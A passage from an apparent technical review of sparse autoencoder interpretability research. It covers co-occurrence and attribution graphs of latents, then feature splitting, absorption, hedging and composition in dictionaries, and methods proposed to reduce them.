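| Latents active besides the hub | Typical phrase |
|---|---|
| "Some of" alone | some of |
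| Both, with "some of" stronger | many of |
| Both, with "all of" stronger | almost all of |
| "All of" alone | all of |

This is good evidence that a combination of latents can have a predictable meaning that none of them has alone. It doesn't show how common this is, because the researchers searched the Gemma clusters of five to seven latents for ones they could interpret. They also found that most latents in clusters still made sense individually.

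Latents can also fire together because the text is ambiguous. GPT-2 has separate latents for "how" in questions and "how" as a matter of degree, as in "how difficult this is". Both fire on phrases that are hard to classify. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model may be uncertain between the two meanings in such cases. If so, the edge would link alternatives rather than parts of one concept.

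A co-occurrence graph can miss related latents too. One cluster in Gemma-2-2b covers the number words from "two" to "ten". A latent for "one" matched the direction for number words better than any latent in the cluster, but it rarely fired with those latents, so the graph left it out.

### A graph of a biology textbook

In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) restricted their graph to a single subject. They used public SAEs for two neighbouring layers, each with about 65,000 latents, and chose the nodes before computing any edges.

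They first compared how the latents fired on a biology textbook and on textbooks of history and geology. From this they shortlisted 30,000 latents that were active enough in the biology book and either more typical of it or concentrated in particular parts of it. An automated judge then used example sentences for each latent to check whether its supposed concept appeared in them, belonged to biology and fitted the biology text better than the other books. This removed latents for punctuation, formatting and general textbook language.

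A latent counted as present in a sentence if its strength on any token exceeded a threshold based on its usual behaviour. It counted as present in a paragraph, subchapter or chapter if it was present in any sentence there. The edge weights were again Jaccard similarities, but Winnicki and colleagues kept each latent's strongest neighbours instead of applying one threshold to the whole graph. This rule can link latents that a single threshold would isolate, but a latent's strongest neighbour may be only weakly related to it.

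To test the graph, the researchers labelled each latent with the chapter where it was most prominent. They then measured what share of total edge weight joined latents from the same chapter, and compared the distances between those latents with the distances between latents from different chapters.

| Unit for counting co-occurrence | Edge weight within chapters | Distance within chapters ÷ distance between chapters |
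|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 87.0% | 0.828 |
| Paragraph | 81.1% | 0.781 |
| Subchapter | 57.5% | 0.849 |
| Chapter | 23.0% | 0.983 |

Counting over whole chapters removes almost all of the structure, presumably because a chapter mentions so many things that most of its latents co-occur.

The high scores for sentences and paragraphs are weaker evidence than they look. The method favoured latents concentrated in certain chapters or subchapters, although it didn't use chapter labels to draw the edges. Two such latents that share sentences will usually also share a chapter. Scores for a graph built without this preference would show how much of the result comes from it.

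Winnicki and colleagues also labelled the edges automatically, using sentences where both latents fire and sentences where only one does. These labels can correct a misleading description of a latent. For example, an edge between latents for "yellow" and "national parks" came mostly from mentions of Yellowstone, so it had little to do with colour.

### Transcoders and attribution

Latents at the same layer and token can't influence each other, so a causal graph has to connect latents in different layers. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, and each layer usually adds to it twice. Attention first adds information from earlier tokens, then the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) adds the result of processing each token separately.

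A transcoder takes the vector that enters an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. The transcoder makes this prediction using many latents, only a few of which are active on a given input. Each latent has one vector for reading and another for writing, so a researcher can calculate how much it contributes to a later latent's input.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied cross-layer transcoders to a small 18-layer model and to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each latent in these transcoders reads at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For each prompt, the researchers built an attribution graph that records which active latents contributed to one another and to the next token.

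The weight of an edge from latent s to latent t is

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the strength of s and w(s→t) is the effect of one unit of s on what t reads. If s has a strength of 4 and each unit adds 0.5, the edge has a weight of 2. If another latent contributes −0.5, the total is 1.5, and t fires if this exceeds its threshold.

This sum is exact only because Ameisen and colleagues fix some of the model's non-linear parts at the values they had on that prompt, including the attention pattern, which determines how much information each token takes from earlier ones. They also add error nodes for everything the transcoder fails to reconstruct. These nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and nobody can interpret them.

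Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, the researchers scale the sizes of the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. A path's strength is the product of its scaled edges, and a node's influence is the sum over all its paths to the output. If A is the matrix of scaled edges, the matrix

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

contains the influence of every node on every other.

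Suppose the output gets 75% of its input from latent P and 25% from latent Q. Half of P's input comes from a word in the prompt and half from an error node, while all of Q's input comes from the word. The word's influence on the output is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625, and the error node's is 0.375.

The researchers then prune nodes and edges with little influence. With the default settings, this removes about nine-tenths of the nodes, and the pruned graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

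The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, many with similar roles. In a prompt about the acronym of the "National Digital Analytics Group", three latents responded to "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for this prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues combined the three latents into a supernode. They group latents by hand, according to what matters for the prompt. They tried clustering by decoder direction and by the graph's edges, but no automatic method produced all the groups they needed.

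Winnicki and colleagues build a causal graph that uses a transcoder to connect the SAE latents of two neighbouring layers, and they automate the grouping of latents. They arrange the latents in a tree by written description, and merge a branch only if no active edge connects latents inside it.

Winnicki and colleagues' edge weights are a rougher measure of influence. If a source latent is active, its edge weight depends on how well its direction matches what a transcoder latent reads, and is scaled by the transcoder latent's full strength. The source's own strength doesn't enter the formula, so a barely active source can get as large a weight as a strongly active one, even if the second contributed nearly all of the transcoder latent's activation. The researchers say that the edges don't identify a unique causal structure.

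### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known attribution graph is for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated whether the model worked out the state first or had only memorised the answer.

The graph contains a path from latents for Dallas to latents for Texas, and another from the word "capital" to latents that promote naming a capital. The two paths meet at latents that promote saying "Austin". A direct link from the Dallas latents to the Austin latents bypasses Texas, so the graph contains both two-step reasoning and a shortcut.

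Because the graph describes the transcoder's version of the computation, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Claude itself. They set the latents in one supernode to negative values and measured the effect on the other supernodes.

- Suppressing Dallas weakened Texas but hardly affected "say a capital". The model then named other state capitals.
- Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but hardly affected Texas.
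- Suppressing "say a capital" led the model to complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

They also suppressed the Texas latents and activated California latents taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the answer depends on an intermediate representation of the state, since a memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not produce Sacramento. Some swaps with places that are not US states also worked but required larger changes.

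The changes in the other supernodes are weaker evidence than the changed answers, because the method holds the edited layers at their altered values and some effects inside the model therefore necessarily agree with the graph. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to effects on the output.

Naming the supernodes also takes judgement. One of the Texas latents responds to law and government in Texas, which is largely irrelevant to this prompt but could matter in another. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes several days of annotating the Dallas graph by hand. It proposes running related prompts and comparing which latents respond, so that the groups depend less on a single example.

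### How much the graphs leave unexplained

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even there the graphs explain only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

A stricter test is to replace the model's MLPs with the transcoder and see whether the output stays the same. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's in 50% of cases. The test used only tokens that the original model had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the rate might be higher on easier tokens.

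An attribution graph always reproduces the output for its own prompt, because error nodes supply whatever the latents fail to reconstruct. A graph explains less of the output when more of the influence starts in those nodes. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output came from the words of the prompt through latents, and the rest came from error nodes. With ordinary transcoders, which are trained separately for each layer, only 37% came from the words of the same prompt.

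Attribution graphs also don't show why the model attends to a particular token. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph linked the answer "B" to a latent for text following that option, but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues consider the graphs essentially useless when the interesting part of the computation is how the model chooses where to attend.

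The graphs also normally omit inactive latents, although a latent's inactivity can matter. In Claude, for example, latents for familiar people suppress latents for being unable to answer. Researchers found the suppressed latents by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

For latents in the graph, influence predicts fairly well what happens in the model itself. Its rank correlation with how much removing one latent affected another was 0.72. One layer after an intervention, the predicted and actual changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the errors grew considerably through later layers.

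### Links that hold across prompts

An attribution graph describes a single prompt. To build a graph that doesn't depend on the prompt, a researcher can take the dot product of what one latent writes and what a later latent reads. Ameisen and colleagues call this a virtual weight. However, many of the largest virtual weights connect unrelated latents that never fire together and so never affect each other.

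One remedy is to bring co-activation into the causal graph:

adjusted weight = virtual weight × E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]

Here aₛ and aₜ are the strengths of the earlier and later latents, and E is the average over tokens. The fraction is the average strength of the earlier latent, weighted by how strongly the later latent fires on each token. It is zero if the two never fire together. In an example with a latent for naming games, many more of the top connections made sense after this adjustment.

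But the adjustment can also delete real links. If one latent always prevents another from firing, the two never fire together, so the adjusted weight is zero even though the influence is strong. The adjustment also makes some tiny virtual weights large, so the adjusted graph partly reflects co-occurrence rather than influence.

An even simpler approach links latents in successive layers when their decoder directions have high cosine similarity. This is a reasonable way to find features that persist from one layer to the next. It is less suited to finding causes, because an earlier latent's influence on a later one depends on the later latent's encoder direction, which this method ignores.

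*Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* tested how many causal links this approach misses. The test used sets of three latents from the small model Pythia-160M:

- a state latent s, active in the running vector after layer 7
- an update latent u, active in what the layer-8 MLP adds
- a target latent t, in the running vector after layer 8

The search looked for cases where t was more active with s and u together than their separate effects would suggest. Its score is

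(E[t | s, u] − E[t | s] − E[t | u] + E[t]) / standard deviation of t

where E[t | s, u] is the average strength of t when both s and u are active. Suppose t averages 0.1 overall, 0.5 when s is active, 0.6 when u is active and 3 when both are. With a standard deviation of 1, the score is 3 − 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 2.

The researchers then removed u's contribution wherever s and u were both active. In 38,125 of 262,735 triples, this changed t by at least two standard deviations. In 88.0% of these strong cases, neither s nor u had a cosine of 0.7 or more with t. With a cutoff of 0.4, the figure was 62.1%.

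Among triples where u and t had a cosine of at least 0.7, removing u had a strong effect in 70.2%, compared with 14.5% of all triples. The links found by matching high cosines are therefore mostly real, but this method misses most real links.

The evidence from a larger model, Gemma-3-4B, is weaker. The test covered only the 30,000 highest-ranked triples, and 53.6% of the strong cases had both cosines below 0.7. With a cutoff of 0.4, the share fell to 18.9%.

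Features with a low cosine in this study can still be related. In Pythia's 768 dimensions, a cosine of 0.3 is far above chance, but the study still counts it as a miss. In most of the strong cases, the cosine between u and t was moderate and the cosine between s and t was near zero.

The main experiment also doesn't prove that s and u produce t jointly, because it removed only u. In a separate test, removing s strongly affected u in 91.9% of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs, so some of the triples may be chains in which s activates u and u activates t. To distinguish a chain from a joint effect, researchers would need to remove s while holding u fixed and see whether t still changes.

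### The comparison with associative memory

In Collins and Loftus's theory of memory, activation passes from a concept to its neighbours along links of different strengths. Something similar happens in the Dallas example. The prompt doesn't mention Texas, but latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, and suppressing the Dallas latents weakens the Texas ones. Each latent adds up contributions of different sizes from other latents, and the paths from Dallas and "capital" meet at "Austin", as the two searches do in Quillian's program.

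However, latents don't pass activation to every latent they occur with. Ameisen and colleagues asked the 18-layer model which sport Michael Jordan plays. Latents for Jordan and for sport were both active, and suppressing either group had a large effect on the answer but a much smaller one on the other group, so the two groups contributed mostly in parallel. Some edges in this graph are negative. For example, basketball latents lower the score for "football".

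In a semantic network, the link between raspberry and blackberry stays in memory even when a person isn't thinking about fruit. Virtual weights resemble such stored links because they are the same for every prompt. The edges of an attribution graph change from prompt to prompt because they also depend on how active each latent is and where the model attends. For example, the link from Dallas to Texas might be much weaker in a prompt about a football game.

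Influence in a transformer also runs only from earlier to later layers, and from earlier to later tokens, so a Texas latent can't strengthen the Dallas latent that activated it. The closest thing to mutual activation appeared in a graph for a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen. With a separate transcoder for each layer, Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent, which started a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark latents that reinforced one another, though each step activated new latents in a later layer. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the repeated Copenhagen latents into the first layer, which made the graph easier to read but hid this interaction.

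Co-occurrence graphs look more like semantic networks, since their edges have no direction and don't change from prompt to prompt. But activation doesn't travel along these edges. The weekday hub and the Friday latent fire together because both respond to the same token, and neither activates the other. To test whether a co-occurrence graph also predicts influence, researchers could strengthen one latent and check whether latents for its neighbours' concepts become more active in later layers. If co-occurrence worked like association in memory, the increase should be largest for the neighbours with the heaviest edges.

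## How a dictionary divides one concept among several features

Two latents can point in similar directions, or share an edge in a graph, because an SAE has split one concept between them. The size of the dictionary causes some of these splits and the sparsity penalty causes others, so a change that fixes one kind can make another worse.

### Splitting

Feature splitting shows up when researchers train dictionaries of different sizes on the same layer. In dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco among 1 million, two among 4 million and eleven among 34 million. In an earlier case, a small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three, one that fired on letters, one on digits and one on encoded ordinary text.

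A larger dictionary also covers rarer concepts. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a dictionary needs roughly a billion live latents, meaning latents that fire, before it has one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of latents never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves around 12 million live latents.

A concept without its own latent can still appear in the reconstruction, because broader latents can specify it together. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to pick out New York City. So a common concept may have many narrow latents, while a rare one may depend on a combination of broad ones.

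### Absorption

Suppose a dictionary has one latent for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should fire on "short", but in *A Is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found that the S latent can fail to fire because the "short" latent already supplies the "starts with S" content. They named this problem absorption. A researcher who relied on the S latent would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent the first letter of "short".

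Sparsity encourages this division. Suppose 10% of tokens start with S and 1% of all tokens are "short". Let s be the direction for starting with S and t the direction for whatever else is specific to "short", both of length one and at right angles to each other. The activation vector for "short" is then s + t, and an SAE can reconstruct it in two ways.

| | S latent fires on | "Short" latent fires on | Direction of the "short" latent | Active latents per token |
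|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 10% of tokens | 1% | t | 0.11 |
| Absorption | 9% of tokens | 1% | s + t | 0.10 |

Reconstruction is perfect with or without absorption, so a penalty on the number of active latents favours absorption, which activates fewer. A penalty on the sum of their strengths also favours absorption, but by less. Once s + t is scaled to length one, the "short" latent must fire at strength 1.41, so the summed strength averages 0.104 per token with absorption and 0.11 without it.

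Absorption also changes what a map of latents shows. The cosine between the S latent and the absorbing latent is 0.71, even though the two directions in the network are at right angles. The latents never fire together, so a co-occurrence graph would show no link between them.

The SAE can use one active latent instead of two only if s and t always have the same relative strength when the word is "short". If the strength of s varied independently, a single latent along s + t would match only one ratio of the two, and the SAE would need a second active latent to correct the error at other ratios.

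### Hedging

A dictionary that is too narrow has the opposite problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call feature hedging. It mixes correlated features because it has no room to represent them separately.

The following example is based on one in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. Suppose every text about pets is about either a dog or a cat, equally often. Its activation vector is p + d or p + c, where p, d and c are orthogonal unit vectors representing pet, dog and cat. The best dictionary depends on how many latents are available.

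| Latents available | Best directions | Squared error per text | Active latents per text | Does one latent fire on all pet texts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p + ½d + ½c | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | p + d and p + c | 0 | 1 | No |
| 3 | p, d and c | 0 | 2 | Yes |

With one latent, the pure pet direction leaves a squared error of 1, and mixing in some of the dog and cat directions halves that error. One latent is active either way, so sparsity plays no part. Hedging therefore comes only from the reconstruction error, unlike absorption, which leaves that error unchanged and comes only from the sparsity penalty.

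With two latents, no separate latent represents the general pet feature, and both latents contain a copy of it. A third latent could represent it separately, but the error is already zero, and using the third latent would double the number of active latents. A sparsity penalty therefore favors leaving the third latent unused, however large the dictionary is.

### Composition

A large dictionary can also merge features that the network represents separately. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents would cover them, with two active for each coloured shape. Nine latents, one for each combination, would need only one active at a time, so a sparsity penalty favours nine if the dictionary is large enough. The nine latents carry no extra information, and the dictionary no longer has a single latent for "blue". That concept is spread over the latents for blue squares,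 blue circles and blue triangles.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues looked for such combinations in a GPT-2 dictionary of 49,152 latents. They trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents on the dictionary's decoder directions, and an average of four meta-latents were active for each direction. The "Einstein" latent broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

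To check that these breakdowns were informative, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% by chance. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong answers were random latents, which the model could often rule out just by recognising a broad topic such as sport.

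The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. That is far above chance, since the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of a random vector in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. But a famous German scientist could also be Max Planck, so some of what identifies Einstein probably lies in the unexplained 45%.

Better evidence suggests that the parts are more than a product of the second autoencoder. The meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size trained directly on GPT-2's activation vectors. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent with its closest match from such a dictionary and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction became only slightly worse. Still, latents in small dictionaries may themselves be mixtures of features, so this doesn't prove that the parts are basic.

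### Does any dictionary size give the right units?

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. They tested completeness by "stitching", which moves latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. The reconstruction improves if a latent adds information that the smaller dictionary lacks, and gets worse if the smaller dictionary already covers that content, because the same vector is then added twice.

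There are too many combinations to test them all, so the researchers used their cosine cutoff to separate novel latents from familiar ones. They added the novel latents one at a time. For the familiar ones, they linked every pair above the cutoff and swapped each connected group for its counterpart.

Of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close match in a dictionary half the size. One of them was the latent for "make sure". On text where it fired, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger dictionary's was 0.29 higher. The smaller dictionary had therefore lost some of this content rather than storing it in a coarser form.

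The researchers moved step by step from 768 latents to 12,288 by adding novel latents and swapping groups of latents. Both kinds of step reduced the error on average. Adding novel latents increased the number of active latents, while swapping groups usually reduced it. Some latents in the larger dictionaries were close to several latents in the smaller one, a pattern that composition would produce but simple splitting would not.

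Leask and colleagues conclude that small dictionaries are incomplete and large ones contain latents that combine simpler parts, so no size gives canonical units. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. The evidence for incompleteness is strong because it comes directly from reconstruction errors. The case against atomic latents is less general because the GPT-2 dictionaries all had the same sparsity penalty, so the experiment didn't test whether a weaker penalty would have left the parts separate.

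### Atoms and molecules

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, argues instead that a network builds its activation vectors from a fixed set of atomic features, and that many learned latents are "molecules", or weighted sums of these atoms. On this view, splitting and mixing are signs that a dictionary is too small or too sparse, and they don't rule out atomic features.

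Their main theorem concerns a network with M atoms, of which at most K are active on any input. Any dictionary that reconstructs every activation vector perfectly must use at least K latents on some input. If the dictionary has fewer than M latents, it must use at least 2K on some input. They compare this to someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree" for the two together. Describing a tree on its own then takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk".

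This theorem assumes that the strengths of active features vary freely, so it doesn't apply to the coloured shapes, where nine latents with one active do better than six with two. If "blue" and "square" always have a strength of 1, a single latent reconstructs their sum exactly. If their strengths vary, for example from 0.3 and 0.9 in one image to 0.9 and 0.3 in another, the activation vectors for blue squares are spread over a plane. A single latent can't reconstruct them all exactly, because it can only produce vectors along one line.

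The same assumption rules out perfect absorption. The disagreement is therefore partly about how independently the strengths of related features vary, which researchers could measure. In spelling, they may hardly vary independently, since "short" always starts with S. But a text can be about dogs and only slightly about pets, or the reverse.

Real dictionaries probably have far fewer latents than there are atoms. Peng and colleagues prove a "recovery principle" for such dictionaries. If a dictionary of m latents comes close to the best possible reconstruction, it recovers every atom that is common enough. An atom is common enough if its frequency exceeds a fixed multiple of the combined frequency of all atoms outside the m most common. The result also requires a suitable sparsity limit and atoms that don't always occur together.

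If the frequency of the i-th most common atom falls as 1/i², a dictionary 100 times larger is guaranteed to recover only 10 times as many atoms. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger proportion of the atoms than this guarantees.

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which each turn a whole text into one vector. Their dictionaries had 512 to 131,072 latents.

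The first prediction was that larger dictionaries would keep many latents from smaller ones. Of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 73% for the Google model and 69% for the Nvidia model had a match in each of the five larger dictionaries. The cutoff for a match was a cosine similarity of 0.7, which is quite loose, since the latent that absorbed "starts with S" in the earlier example would count as a match for the S latent. Matching latents by when they fire avoids this problem, and it still gave 60% for the Google model and 66% for the Nvidia model. Most latents in these dictionaries therefore remain in larger ones without splitting into narrower latents.

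Dictionaries trained on different collections of text should also share their most common atoms. Between 26% and 59% of directions had a match across collections, compared with at most 15% of the axes found by PCA.

The third and most distinctive prediction was that general latents lost through splitting would return in larger dictionaries. The table shows how often, in dictionaries for the Google model, the latent for words starting with "a" fired on words with four different beginnings.

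| Latents in dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired on most words with those beginnings. Each combined its own direction with about a third of the general "a" direction, as expected from the absorption example. In the largest dictionary, the general latent reappeared alongside the narrow ones.

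However, the researchers changed the sparsity limit along with the dictionary size, allowing 32 active latents per text in the smaller dictionaries and 128 in the largest. When they allowed 128 in every dictionary, the general latent no longer disappeared at intermediate sizes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a tight sparsity limit causes splitting, but weaker evidence that size alone brings lost latents back. Peng and colleagues suggest that excessive sparsity may be the main cause.

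If the theory is right, latents can be close together on a map because each contains a copy of the same atom. The researchers compared 22 latents for beginnings such as "ap" and "ad" in two of the Google model's dictionaries. The median cosine between them was 0.144 in the dictionary with 32,768 latents and 0.008 in the one with 131,072. The cosine between random directions would typically differ from zero by about 0.018. The sparsity limit had doubled here as well. The researchers suggest that the latents around the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet are close because each contains a copy of a shared San Francisco atom.

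If so, such a map still correctly shows that the concepts have a part in common, but the distances on it are weaker evidence of how the network arranges its features. This can't explain every case where related features lie close together, because Karkada and colleagues found the circle of months in word embeddings without an SAE. Letters at the start of a word may also be unusually easy to separate, and Peng and colleagues have not yet tested their predictions on the token-by-token activation vectors inside a language model, which most research on splitting uses.

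### Latents that mix several concepts

The same dictionaries also contain single latents that cover several concepts. One latent in the Google model's 4,096-latent dictionary fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers, Kafka's *The Metamorphosis* and questions about the robots in the *Transformers* films. Peng and colleagues wrote its direction as a sum of latents from the largest dictionary, which had separate latents for the films, the electrical device and the general idea of change. A question about whether Autobots are stronger than Decepticons strongly activated the film latent but didn't activate most of the others in the sum.

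Latents from the largest dictionary may break down further, so treating them as atoms is a convenience. The weighted sum also doesn't fully predict when the mixed latent fires. Many texts that activated the latent for change did not activate the mixed latent.

The usual methods of describing latents can hide such mixtures because they give each latent a single description. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 texts that strongly activated a unit, sorted them into five clusters by meaning, and had a language model describe each cluster. They scored each description by how often a text written to fit it activated the unit more than a random text did, so a score of 0.5 is chance.

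For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for an earlier method that gave only one. Choosing the best of five is itself an advantage, and the average over all five was only 0.65. SAE latents showed no gain. In GPT-2 small, the best of five scored 0.57, the same as a single description, and in Gemma it scored 0.54, compared with 0.58 for a single description. This is consistent with latents being less mixed than neurons. But scores this close to chance mean that neither method described the latents well, so the results can't show how many concepts a latent has.

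### Conditions for one latent per concept

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, set out what a dictionary would need for latents and concepts to correspond one to one:

- No two latents stand for the same concept.
- Every concept has a latent.
- No latent stands for more than one concept.
- No latent goes unused.

They add that only a few latents should be active on any input. This condition is for human readers, who couldn't make sense of an explanation with a thousand terms, and is unrelated to the correspondence itself.

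A dictionary with fewer latents than concepts must leave some concepts out or combine several in one latent, while one with more must have some latents that go unused or duplicate others. The right number depends on how finely the concepts are divided, so Zhang and Wang define the correspondence between latents and concepts for a set of concepts chosen in advance at a stated level of detail. A dictionary could be the right size for "dog" and "cat" but too small to cover every breed. This fits the advice of Leask and colleagues to choose a dictionary size for each task.

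Absorption shows how the condition that people can understand the latents can conflict with the other conditions. It reduces the number of active latents, but leaves a latent for "words that start with S, except 'short'", which is not a sensible concept to include in a list.

Averages over a whole dictionary can also hide failures, because some latents contribute much more than others. In the dictionaries that Zhang and Wang examined, the ten latents that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation on each input, and more than 30% in some dictionaries. Across hundreds of SAEs, the latents with the largest shares of activation were harder to interpret and more often duplicated. An average that counts every latent equally therefore understates how much these problems affect the dictionary in use.

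Sparser dictionaries tended to depend more on these dominant latents. This held for 17 of 18 combinations of size and design in GPT-2 small. Greater sparsity may therefore concentrate the reconstruction in a few latents without separating concepts any better.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues introduced in 2025, nest small dictionaries inside larger ones. For example, an SAE might reconstruct each activation vector three times, using its first 1,000 latents, its first 4,000, and all 16,000. Training minimizes the sum of the three errors, which pushes the first 1,000 latents to reconstruct the vector without the later ones.

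This discourages absorption. Suppose the inner dictionary has the S latent but not the one for "short". If the S latent does not fire on "short", the inner dictionary reconstructs nothing of s + t and has a squared error of 2. If the S latent fires, the error is 1. Since "short" makes up 1% of tokens, absorption adds 0.01 to the average squared error and removes an average of 0.01 active latents per token. It lowers the total loss only if the penalty for one active latent is greater than the penalty for one unit of squared error, whereas in an ordinary SAE any penalty on active latents is enough.

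Nesting does not reduce hedging and can encourage it. An inner dictionary is narrow by design, so if it had room for only one latent about pets, it would still learn p + ½d + ½c. Peng and colleagues argue that a large ordinary SAE with a suitable sparsity limit could recover general and specific features together, which would make nesting less necessary.

### Penalising latents that are easy to take apart

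Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, turns the test for composition into part of the training. A small meta-SAE trains alongside the main one and tries to reconstruct its decoder directions. For each direction d, the main SAE pays a penalty of

exp(−‖d − d̂‖² / σ²)

where d̂ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction and σ² sets how quickly the penalty falls as the error grows. With σ² = 1, a squared error of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.90, and an error of 1 gives 0.37. Training alternates between the two autoencoders, so the main SAE keeps moving its directions away from whatever the meta-SAE has learned to rebuild.

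With 20,480 latents for one layer of GPT-2 large, the best setting reduced the average size of the phi coefficient between latents by 7.5%. Descriptions of the latents were also slightly better at helping a language model tell real activating texts from altered ones, with the score rising from 0.230 to 0.248, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the reconstruction was less accurate, and substituting it for the original activations increased GPT-2's prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary SAE.

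These gains are small, and the reduction in phi may be smaller than it looks. Levinson compares the result with one ordinary SAE whose average was 0.00227, but reports an average of 0.00215 for four others. Against those four, the reduction would be only about 2%, if the measurements are comparable. The improvement in descriptions was also uneven, with the new SAE ahead in just 51.6% of matched pairs. A stronger penalty increased co-occurrence instead of reducing it, which Levinson attributes to forcing apart directions that have good reason to be close.

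In the examples, the method separates different uses of a word. In Gemma 2 9B, one latent for "cookies" in an ordinary SAE corresponded to three in the jointly trained one, one about baking and two about web browsers. The two senses were separated, but the browser sense was split across two latents. For "too", both new latents had lower description scores than the one they replaced. The Gemma autoencoders had not finished training, so Levinson treats those results only as a sign that the method may work on larger models.

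### Letting neighbouring patches inform one another

In image models, an SAE can split one concept spatially among several latents. One latent might fire on part of a lawn and another on an adjacent part, with neither covering the whole lawn. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* attributes this partly to a loss computed separately for each patch. Shuffling an image's patches leaves the total loss unchanged, so training doesn't favor a latent that covers a region over one that covers scattered pieces of it.

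The paper's remedy, Spatial-SAE, divides the strengths at each patch into a smooth part and a local part. The smooth part is estimated by the encoder from neighbouring patches, without looking at the patch itself, and the local part accounts for what remains. An extra term in the loss penalises differences between neighbours in the smooth part:

½μ Σ wᵢⱼ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖²

where sᵢ is the list of smooth strengths at patch i, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between neighbouring patches i and j, and μ sets the size of the penalty. A matching term encourages contrast between neighbours in the local part, which is meant for edges and small objects.

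On artificial data with known concepts, Spatial-SAE recovered the concepts better than an ordinary SAE in about 96% of comparisons. The spatial penalty accounted for part of this improvement. When the researchers kept the two-part design and changed only the penalty, detection scores rose by up to 6.9 percentage points. On photographs processed by the image model DINOv2, the researchers found the best latent for each labelled class and divided its detection score by that of a trained linear probe. This ratio rose from 57.5% to 65.4% in one type of SAE.

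Objects in photographs are usually connected regions, so a method that favours connected regions has an advantage on some of these measures. That advantage is fair if the aim is to find objects, but it doesn't prove that the new latents match the network's own features better. A language model that wasn't told which method had produced each latent also rated the new ones as more consistent in meaning across images.

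Reconstruction usually became worse, especially for fine detail. The paper argues that this is expected because, at a fixed level of sparsity, the dictionary with the lowest error may mix concepts. Choosing an SAE by reconstruction error alone could therefore select against the latents a researcher wants.

### Divisions that come from the network

The disappearing latent for words starting with "a" is the clearest case of training causing a division, since the latent came back when Peng and colleagues relaxed the sparsity limit. Training probably also caused the fragmentation of visual concepts. DINOv2's activation vectors carry information about neighbouring patches that an ordinary SAE's loss ignores, and including that information reduced the fragmentation.

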